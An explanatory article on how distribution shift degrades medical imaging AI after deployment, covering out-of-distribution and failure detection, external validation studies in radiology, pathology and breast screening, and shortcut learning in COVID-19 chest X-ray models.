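# Why medical imaging AI fails after deployment, and how out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimates can warn of it

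## What is distribution shift, and what can a warning system detect?

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses radiographs, CT and MRI scans, mammograms or photographs of the retina and returns a finding, such as the probability of pneumonia or the outline of a tumour. Most systems are deep neural networks, models with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to images labelled by experts. A model that scores well on its developers' test images can do worse at another hospital or on another scanner. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. These errors often have no outward sign, so researchers have built detectors that run alongside the model and warn when its output may be unreliable.

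A diagnostic classifier takes one image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A chest X-ray model with two labels might return 0.83 for pneumonia and 0.17 for no pneumonia. Its final step, the softmax function, rescales the network's raw scores to sum to one for any image. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, gives the example of a chest radiograph that mistakenly enters an eye clinic's retinal workflow, where the software may still produce a probability.

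A segmentation model labels every point of an image, for example as liver, tumour or background. The image is often a three-dimensional block of voxels, the 3D counterpart of pixels. Clinicians use the resulting outlines to measure organs or plan radiotherapy. Researchers compare the model's outline with one that an expert drew, most often using the Dice score, which is twice the number of voxels the two outlines share divided by the sum of their sizes, or 2|A∩B| / (|A|+|B|). The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If each outline covers 1,000 voxels and they share 800, Dice is 0.80. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider 0.80 acceptable for liver outlines in the clinic but prefer 0.95, since outlines that good are unlikely to need editing.

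Developers typically divide their labelled images into a training set, a validation set for monitoring the fit, and a test set that they hold back until the end. If they split at random, the test images come from the same scanners, the same kind of patients and the same annotators as the training images. Both sets are then independent draws from one joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the image and y the label, and the test error estimates only the error on future cases from p(x, y). A survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), calls this the no-shift condition, and the usual expectation that a fitted model will generalise depends on it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that clinical use often violates the condition, and that a hospital may have no easy way to find out because new cases arrive without confirmed labels. They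 add that developers tend to reuse the same test set over many rounds of improvement, which makes even the test error measured during development too optimistic over time.

### How the data can change

The joint distribution of images x and labels y, p(x, y), can be written as p(y|x) p(x) or as p(x|y) p(y). Here p(x) describes which images occur, p(y) how common each label is, p(y|x) how likely a label is given the image, and p(x|y) which images occur with a given label. The kinds of shift differ in which of these terms changes.

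Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Castro and colleagues imagine a model that outlines brain tumours, trained on scans from a 3-tesla research MRI machine and then used on scans from conventional 1.5-tesla machines. The tumours are the same, but the image quality differs. A change in the patients' ages also alters p(x), since brains change in size and appearance with age. Castro and colleagues call the first case acquisition shift and the second population shift, whereas Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) count both as covariate shift in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*.

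A model can fail even when the correct relation between image and label, p(y|x), has not changed, because the model only approximates that relation, and only where it had training examples. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), another survey, warns against assuming that a model needs no adapting just because p(y|x) is unchanged.

Under prevalence shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y), the appearance of each condition, stays the same. Suppose a pneumonia classifier comes from a hospital where 20% of films show pneumonia, and moves to a screening clinic where 1% do. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given the film equal the odds before anyone looked, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the film. A film that justified a probability of 50% in the hospital carries evidence of strength 4, because it lifted odds of 1 to 4 up to 1 to 1. In the clinic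 the same film gives odds of 4 to 99, or about 4%. An uncorrected model still returns 50%. Nothing about the film is unusual, so no inspection of single images can reveal the problem. (Roschewitz and colleagues write the definition with p(y|x) fixed instead. They create the shift, however, by resampling images according to their labels, which holds p(x|y) fixed and therefore moves p(y|x).)

The relation between image and label can also change while the images stay the same. Two hospitals may grade the density of the same mammogram differently because their radiologists follow different scales or have different experience, so p(y|x) differs between the sites. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and see no clear remedy without some assumption about how the labelling changed. A hospital may have to relabel part of its data.

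Semantic shift occurs when a class that was absent from training appears in deployment, so p(y) for that label is no longer zero. A chest classifier whose only labels are "normal" and "bacterial pneumonia" has no correct answer for a patient with COVID-19. Yet *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* classifies a new pandemic disease as covariate shift, treating it as a change in the patient population. Which category applies seems to depend on the labels. If they name causes, COVID-19 is a new class, but if the label is "opacity in the lung", COVID-19 is a new appearance of an existing class. The distinction is even less clear in segmentation. *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) observes that a segmentation model can correctly assign an unknown finding to the background, so researchers can still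 grade its output.

In practice, several terms often change together, which matters because the remedies differ. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, lightly recalibrating the model's outputs often corrects a prevalence shift, but it can badly distort the probabilities when the real cause is a new scanner. The two causes can be hard to tell apart because a change in image quality sometimes alters the spread of model outputs in much the same way as a change in disease frequency.

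### Unusual input, wrong output, changed stream

A warning system can check three things. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether an individual input is unusual compared with the training data; inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution (ID). Failure detection checks whether an individual output is wrong. Drift detection checks whether the stream of cases, or the model's performance on it, has changed over time.

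OOD detection and failure detection both judge one case at a time, and researchers often use one as a stand-in for the other. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate them formally. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs for which f(x) equals the true answer. A perfect failure detector rejects everything outside that set. A perfect OOD detector rejects everything outside the training distribution, and the correctness of f(x) plays no part. Retraining the model on the same data changes its scope but leaves the in-distribution set where it was. The two sets overlap imperfectly, which leaves four possible cases:

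| | Output correct | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Input resembles the training data** | A routine scan, outlined well | A routine scan with a small tumour that the model misses; an OOD detector gives no warning |
| **Input differs from the training data** | A scan from a new machine, outlined well; an OOD warning is a false alarm | A liver scan with abdominal fluid and a stent, outlined badly; an OOD warning is useful |

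The liver case comes from an earlier study, recounted by Woodland and colleagues, in which clinicians accepted 96% of a model's liver outlines. The two scans it handled poorly contained fluid in the abdomen and a stent, neither of which had appeared in training. Models also make errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues report that their image classifier mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 pictures it was trained on. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, point out that every scan from a new hospital is strictly speaking OOD, though perhaps only some of the outlines fail. A perfect OOD detector would therefore flag every scan from that hospital, including those the model outlined well.

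A classifier's probabilities measure uncertainty about which of the known labels fits an image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this differs from uncertainty about whether any of those labels fits. A model that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Conversely, an ordinary image of a cat or dog may be ambiguous.

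Drift is a property of a group of cases. Roschewitz and colleagues test for it by comparing a batch of recent images, between 100 and 1,000 in their chest X-ray experiments, with a reference set from the time of validation. Drift can occur even when no individual scan is unusual, for example when pneumonia becomes twice as common in winter. A single knee X-ray among chest X-rays is OOD, but it doesn't mean that the images have drifted. A per-scan detector is therefore not enough for hospitals that monitor a model over months.

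### Near-OOD, far-OOD and the missing boundary

Researchers classify out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by how far they lie from the training data. Far-OOD inputs are grossly different, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest model. Near-OOD inputs differ subtly, such as a chest X-ray from a new scanner, or one showing a pacemaker when no training images did. Far-OOD detection can be very easy. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, simple software that measured 39 features, such as roundness and dark corners, distinguished retinal photographs from other images almost without error. Training on examples of both groups gave the software an advantage, but a hospital can't assume that its detector was trained on the kinds of unusual images it will receive.

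Papers define OOD, near-OOD and far-OOD differently, so results under the same name may not be comparable. *MARVEL* (2026) classes a change of acquisition device as near-OOD and everyday photographs as far-OOD. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), near-OOD means an unseen class from the same dataset, such as diseased images when the model was trained only on healthy ones, and far-OOD means a different dataset. *COOkeD* (2025) departs furthest from hospital usage. It reserves OOD for new classes and treats images with covariate shift, such as those from a new scanner, as ID because the classifier should cope with them. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that even "near" benchmarks of this type omit changes of scanner and site, which are still closer to the training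 data and may matter more.

The disagreement arises because shift comes in degrees. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs step by step, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is hard to say whether the photographs at the first step, most of which were still classified correctly, were already out of distribution (OOD). Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that anyone who could state an absolute boundary in advance would already have a perfect OOD detector. They therefore define OOD separately for each experiment, for example as skin photographs with ink marks when the training photographs had none.

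Woodland and colleagues instead classify scans by how well the model performs on them. They label a scan ID if the model's outline reaches a Dice score of 0.95 and OOD if it does not, and they lower the threshold to 0.80 when fewer than two scans would reach 0.95. The same scan can therefore be ID for one model and OOD for another. This is sensible for a clinic, but it means that the figures they report for OOD detection measure failure detection.

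### How researchers score a detector

A detector scores how unusual each image is and gives a warning when the score passes a threshold. The usual measure of its performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD images flagged against the share of ID images wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen ID image. Suppose two OOD scans score 0.9 and 0.6, and three ID scans score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The OOD scan scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

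The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital has to pick one. Vasiliuk and colleagues argue that much of the average comes from thresholds no clinic would use, because they would reject a large part of the ID scans. Many papers therefore also report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR95), but they differ in which class they count as positive. Suppose a test set has 1,000 ID scans and 100 OOD scans. Vasiliuk and colleagues treat ID as positive, so they set the threshold to let 950 of the ID scans pass, and an FPR95 of 20% means that 20 of the OOD scans also pass. Woodland and colleagues treat OOD as positive (and use 90% rather than 95%). At 95%, their convention would set the threshold to flag 95 of the OOD scans, and a rate of 20% would mean 200 false alarms among the ID scans.

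The definition of ID can change which detector performs better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares the simplest detector, which uses the classifier's highest probability as its score, with GradNorm on everyday photographs. The simplest detector's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all the ordinary test images counted as ID, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones counted.

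A high AUROC also does not show whether the detected shift made the model less accurate. Vasiliuk and colleagues measured both detection and loss of accuracy on 3D scans. For a model that outlines vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour of the nerve for hearing and balance, a change of MRI scanner lowered Dice by only 0.03, yet three detectors recognised the scans from the new scanner with an AUROC of 1.0. For a model that outlines lung nodules on CT, scans of COVID-19 patients lowered Dice by 0.50, but the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.88. AUROC was therefore higher for the shift that did less harm. They propose scoring a detector by the loss of Dice that remains after the scans it flags are removed, which they call Expected Performance Drop.

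Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector and tested it on 27 collections of OOD images with two network designs, using natural photographs rather than medical scans. Even when the OOD images belonged to entirely new classes, the easiest setting for such a detector, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes, and it missed more under covariate shift. It missed them because the classifier made those mistakes on images that were not OOD.

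## How much accuracy do diagnostic models lose outside the lab?

Researchers measure the loss by testing a trained model on labelled images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data, which is called external validation. They compare the result with the model's score on an internal test, which uses held-out images from the training hospital. Published losses range from zero to more than 20 percentage points. Some of that range comes from how researchers make the comparison, and some from decision thresholds that a hospital can reset.

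### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a deep network trained at some hospitals also performs well at others. They knew of no earlier study that had tested this for deep networks in radiology. They gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same standard network on radiographs from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept the Indiana radiographs for testing. The AUROC here measures diagnostic performance, meaning how well the model ranks radiographs with pneumonia above those without it.

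| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIH** | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| **Mount Sinai** | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| **Both** | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse on films from the other's hospital than on films from their own. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana films, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the study could have missed a moderate loss there. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model in Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

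The model trained at both hospitals had the largest loss. Its AUROC was 0.931 on a mixed test set from NIH and Mount Sinai and 0.815 in Indiana. But the table shows that it scored well below 0.931 at each hospital alone. The mixed set was easier because 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with only 1% of the NIH films. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, regardless of what the lungs look like, gives an AUROC of 0.861. A network can do much the same by recognising which hospital a film came from, a form of shortcut learning that doesn't help in Indiana. This model still had the highest score of the three in Indiana, though the confidence intervals overlap.

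Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, in which 5% had pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 on the mixed test set and 0.732 in Indiana, so it lost almost nothing. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the mixed set and 0.641 in Indiana.

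Even for the two single-hospital models, the size of the loss depends on the comparison. One hospital's films may be harder to classify, or its labels less strict. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted a film as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, recommends keeping the test images fixed where possible and comparing an outside model with a local one, which means reading down the columns of the table instead of along the rows. The two readings disagree about which model loses more. Along the rows, the Mount Sinai model loses 0.085 when tested at NIH, and the NIH model loses 0.055 when tested at Mount Sinai. Down the columns, the Mount Sinai model scores 0.033 below the local model at NIH, while the NIH model scores 0.107 below the local model at Mount Sinai.

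### The typical loss in radiology

Single studies can't show how common such losses are. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies that appeared between January 2015 and April 2021 and covered 86 algorithms. They put the performance measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared internal with external results:

- 70 algorithms (81%) did at least slightly worse on external data.
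- 42 (49%) lost 0.05 or more, for example a fall from 0.90 to 0.85.
- 21 (24%) lost 0.10 or more.

About half of the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing. No study characteristic predicted which algorithms would lose more.

The studies covered different diseases, body parts and performance measures, so Yu and colleagues could not pool them into one average loss. The external datasets were usually smaller than the internal ones, which makes each difference in performance less certain. Yu and colleagues also advise caution about algorithms that did better on external data, since training images may have leaked into the test set or the external patients may have been unrepresentative. Publication bias could also distort the counts. If developers tend not to publish poor external results, the true losses are larger than those reported.

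### Tumour detection at an unfamiliar hospital

Accuracy falls much further on Camelyon17-WILDS, the pathology dataset in WILDS. It contains small square patches cut from images of stained lymph node tissue from patients with breast cancer. A model must decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Half of the patches do, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The model is trained on 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and its final test is on 85,054 from a different hospital. Standard networks averaged 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new one. WILDS cites earlier research that attributes most of the variation between hospitals in this kind of data to differences in staining.

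Networks trained in the same way can differ widely in accuracy at a new hospital. The WILDS researchers trained a network ten times with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting values and the order of the patches. Accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. When they selected models by accuracy at the training hospitals, the ten runs averaged 98.7% on patches from those hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 65.8% at the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 4.9. A developer could not have used an internal test to choose which of these networks to deploy there.

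A hospital won't necessarily see a loss this large, because the WILDS researchers chose datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy and left out others with real shifts but small losses. The internal accuracy figure is also probably too high. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the model was trained on neighbouring tissue with the same stain. The final test covers only ten slides from one hospital, and their tissue may be harder to classify.

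However, the loss is reproducible. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the standard network and measured an accuracy of 96.6% on familiar patches, 78.7% at one unfamiliar hospital (a loss of 18 points) and 67.3% at another (a loss of 29 points). Because this experiment followed the original setup, it doesn't show how newer kinds of network would perform.

WILDS also tested three training methods that use each image's hospital of origin and are intended to make a model more robust. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the network's internal features, IRM penalises features that would need a different final classifier at each hospital, and Group DRO concentrates on the hospital where the model does worst. Their accuracies at the new hospital were 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% respectively, all below the 70.3% of ordinary training, though results varied enough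 between runs that the differences may be partly due to chance.

### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

A classifier can fail at a new hospital because it no longer ranks sick patients above healthy ones, or because its threshold is in the wrong place. The AUROC measures only the ranking. Suppose a mammography model gives four healthy women scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20, gives a woman with cancer 0.60, and recalls anyone above 0.11 for more tests. It recalls the woman with cancer and one healthy woman. If a new machine produces slightly different images that add 0.07 to every score, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 1.0, but the model now recalls three healthy women instead of one. Raising the threshold to 0.18 restores the original decisions without changing the model.

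Changing the threshold can't fix a model that has become worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones. If healthy patients now score higher than sick ones, any threshold low enough to flag the sick patients will also flag the healthy ones. The losses between NIH and Mount Sinai are ranking losses, because Zech and colleagues measured them as AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The Camelyon17 losses could come from the ranking or the threshold, since accuracy depends on both. So the fall in accuracy from 93% to 70% doesn't show how much a new threshold would recover.

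Under prevalence shift, the chance that a positive result is correct can change even when the ranking and the error rates stay the same. For example, a test might have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of people with the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of people without it. The table shows this test's results for 1,000 patients at each of two sites, a hospital where 30% have the disease and a screening clinic where 1% do.

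| | Hospital (30% have the disease) | Clinic (1% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sick patients flagged** | 270 of 300 | 9 of 10 |
| **Healthy patients flagged** | 70 of 700 | 99 of 990 |
| **Positive results that are right** | 270 of 340 (79%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| **Negative results that are right** | 630 of 660 (95%) | 891 of 892 (99.9%) |

The images have not changed, and the test is correct for 90% of patients in both places. A validation study that reported only accuracy, sensitivity or AUROC would show no loss. Yet 11 out of 12 positive results at the clinic are false, so a doctor there who trusts a positive result as much as a colleague at the hospital does will usually be wrong.

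Recalibrating the software so that it reports 8% instead of 79% doesn't make the image more informative. The clinic can raise the threshold so that more of its positive results are right, but it will then miss more sick patients.

In the chest X-ray study, Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately at each site so that the model detected about 95% of pneumonia cases. For the model trained on data from both hospitals, 49% of positive results were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.3% were correct in Indiana, where only 1% of the films showed pneumonia. Specificity was also lower in Indiana (23%, compared with 45% at Mount Sinai). But even with Mount Sinai's specificity, only about 1.8% of Indiana's positive results would have been correct, so the difference in prevalence accounts for nearly all of the fall.

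### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

The decision threshold was the main problem when researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial AI system for breast screening, on past cases from the Scottish screening service in Grampian. Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, carried the CE mark that European regulation requires. It examines the four standard X-ray views of a woman's breasts and gives a score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.1117 meant she should return for further tests. The researchers used mammograms from 55,916 women who attended screening between April 2016 and March 2019.

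Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for cancers that the screening service had found. At its standard threshold, it flagged 438 of the 450 women with such cancers. But it would have recalled 47.7% of all the women, compared with the 5.0% that the service recalled. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers, including Hologic, which made the Grampian machines, but had not yet evaluated it on the model used there, the Selenia Dimensions.

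The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 screens from Grampian to work out a local threshold. The company's first attempt was 0.2938. When the researchers plotted the monthly recall rate at this threshold, they saw it jump on four machines, at a different date on each. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8, according to the information stored with the images. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, had no upgrade during the study.

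Mia's monthly recall rate rose from 8.3–13.2% under version 1.7 to 23.8–38.6% under version 1.8, although nobody had changed Mia itself. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have changed how the images looked, but it did not visibly worsen the human readers' performance. The first radiologist to read each case had monthly recall rates of 3.8–6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5–7.9% afterward, and found a slightly higher share of the cancers after the upgrade.

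Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. The researchers compared these with the original threshold on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used for the adjustment:

| | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia, original threshold** | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 of 303 |
| **Mia, new thresholds** | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 of 303 |
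| **First human reader** | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 of 303 |

With the new thresholds, Mia recalled about 16,000 fewer women but missed 21 cancers that the original threshold would have caught. It still recalled more than twice as many women as the human reader. It also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers missed at routine screening and found before the next appointment.

Recalibration repaired much of the damage here, but it needed data that a hospital doesn't have on the day of an upgrade. The screens Kheiron received included 200 women with confirmed cancer and 4,000 whose clear result was confirmed at a screening three years later. Too few cancers dated from after the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply 35 more. Recalibration also depended on someone noticing the jump in the recall rate, which the researchers could see because they had plotted the rate month by month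 for each machine. An average for the whole period would have concealed it. The study covers one product at one screening centre, so it shows that a routine upgrade can cause this failure, but not how often that happens.

Screening data contain many such versions. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, from July 2026, counted them in a large collection of mammography studies. Hologic machines produced 71% of the studies, but Hologic's Selenia Dimensions produced only 1.8% with software version 1.7 and 2.5% with version 1.8. A developer could therefore train on tens of thousands of Hologic images and include very few from the version a particular clinic uses.

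### Deployment studies and reviews from 2025 and 2026

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found the same pattern in Google's mammography system, which they evaluated in the English screening programme. On archived images from 115,973 women at five screening services, the system found more of the cancers than the first human reader (54% against 44%, counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later). Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. Its performance held up across all five services and was broadly consistent across the three manufacturers' machines. But women examined on the Selenia Dimensions had a recall rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for those examined on an older Hologic model. The Selenia Dimensions is also the machine on which Mia recalled too many women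 in Grampian.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the system live at 12 sites in London during the winter of 2023–24. It processed 9,266 cases without affecting any patient's care. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the archived images with the same short follow-up. However, its threshold came from data about eight years old, and at the two services that ran the sites it recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

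After about two weeks the team raised the threshold so that the system would recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. The first service met that target, with the system recalling 6.7% of women and the first reader 4.7%. The second service missed it, because the system recalled 10% and the first reader 4.7%. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to newer machines, human readers who had become more selective since 2016, and changes in the mix of patients. They expect new thresholds can compensate for moderate drift, but larger changes in how machines produce images may require retraining.

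The team had to judge the threshold by the recall rate because it did not yet know which women had cancer. The recall rate can rise because the scores have shifted or because more of the women have cancer, and in London the share with cancer was higher in the second period. The trial contained only 73 cancers, and the results varied considerably from week to week. A service of this size could notice within weeks that its system recalls too many women, but would take much longer to notice that the system had begun to miss cancers.

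*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany, 260,739 of whom had their mammograms read with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. This is good evidence that AI can help in routine screening at scale, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the software would lose on its own, because radiologists could overrule a bad output. They also chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

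*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review from February 2026, also found no sign of a loss. It pooled studies of models that detect age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, in photographs of the eye. The nine studies with external validation had an average sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 94%, compared with 90% and 91% in the five studies without it. The two groups tested different models on different patients, so this comparison could have missed losses in individual models. Average specificity was 85% in the two studies that used smartphone cameras, compared with 93% for desktop cameras, but the confidence interval for smartphones ran from 49% to 97%.

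For most other diagnostic tasks, recent reviews found too few suitable studies to update the figures from Yu and colleagues. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, from October 2025, applied strict criteria to research published since 2022 and found only six studies with both internal and external validation, mainly of CT and MRI. It concluded that models generally transfer poorly, but the six studies were too different to combine into an average loss of accuracy, and all used past cases. *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*, from September 2026, covered 15 studies, of which seven tested their model on external data and none tested it in a working clinic.

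## What do diagnostic models learn that stops working elsewhere?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training images. This procedure doesn't distinguish signs of disease from other patterns that accompany the label. If images of sick patients also differ from images of healthy patients in some medically irrelevant way, the network can use that difference, which will also raise its score on held-out images from the same source. Such a feature is called a shortcut. Because it predicts the label in the training set for reasons unrelated to disease, it may not predict the label at another hospital.

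### A shortcut in COVID-19 chest X-rays

During 2020, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected a flaw in the training data (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Developers had often taken positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

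To test this, the researchers trained a standard network on data of the same type. The COVID-19 films came from a public collection on GitHub, which held 408 radiographs gathered from scientific papers and websites. The negatives were 112,120 films from NIH. They also built a second dataset that they expected to be safer, with 1,596 COVID-19 films from hospitals around Valencia in Spain and 96,270 negative films from one hospital in the same region. The table gives each model's AUROC for detecting COVID-19:

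| Trained on | Tested on held-out films from the same dataset | Tested on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **GitHub and NIH** | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| **Valencia region** | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Random guessing scores 0.5, so the first model lost about half of its advantage over chance. The second model lost more, even though its films came from a single region.

A fall in AUROC doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. Papers tend to print films with obvious disease, but the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive Valencia films might show nothing in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, counting a Valencia film as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The model trained on Valencia data then had an AUROC of 0.973 on that data and 0.74 on the other dataset. Most of the gap remained, and simpler models did not close it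 either.

The researchers then looked for the features themselves, starting with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. To measure this influence, they gradually blended a reference film into the film under study and added up how strongly the output responded to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image edges and laterality markers (the letters that show the patient's left or right side). The style of these markers differed between the collections.

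A saliency map shows where the influential pixels are, but not which of their features matter. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered films to the new class.

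The most direct evidence came from editing films by hand. When the researchers swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative film, the model's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative film, but fell only from above 99.9% to about 99% for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative film's probability by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive film's probability by as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative film to the top corners, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 films, also multiplied the odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold. Because these figures describe individual films, they show that the model could depend on a marker, but not how often a marker decided the result.

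Covering the markers would not solve the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. These properties extend over the whole image, including the lungs.

An external test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. In the Valencia data, 58% of the COVID-19 films were front-to-back exposures, compared with 5% of the negative films. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of exposure, and the patient's sex, in either dataset. If either feature is related to COVID-19 at both sites, a model can use it to gain accuracy at both. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease. This conclusion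 is less certain than the loss of performance itself, because they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shared shortcuts.

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports the researchers' advice that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative films. The disease rates must also be similar across hospitals. Otherwise, a model can rank many films correctly just by recognising the hospital, as was possible with the combined NIH and Mount Sinai films in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues.

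### Models that tie on the test set

DeGrave and colleagues had to rebuild the COVID-19 models because developers had published instructions rather than the trained networks. DeGrave told Physics World that one set of instructions could produce a range of models, because training is partly random. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as a separate cause of failure.

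Training selects a model f with a low expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] on the training distribution P, where x is an image, y its label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. A training procedure is underspecified if many different models reach nearly the same low R(f). A held-out test set drawn from P estimates only R(f), so it cannot distinguish between these models.

Suppose that at the training hospital, every sick patient's chest film shows a lung opacity and carries a certain marker, and no healthy patient's film has either. A model that scores films by the opacity alone and a model that scores them by the marker alone will both be perfect on the test set. At a hospital that never uses the marker, the first model is still perfect, but the second misses every sick patient. Which model a developer gets may depend on the random starting weights.

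Now suppose that all the sick patients have the marker but only 90% show an opacity. The second model then scores higher on the test set, so a developer who selects for accuracy will choose the model that fails elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They cite an earlier study of a skin cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have been based on information that was not in the photograph.

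Models trained the same way should share the same defect if the failure is structural. If the cause is underspecification, they score equally well on the test set but behave differently at the new site. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by changing only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. They then compared the models on stress tests, which check a particular behaviour that the ordinary test set does not.

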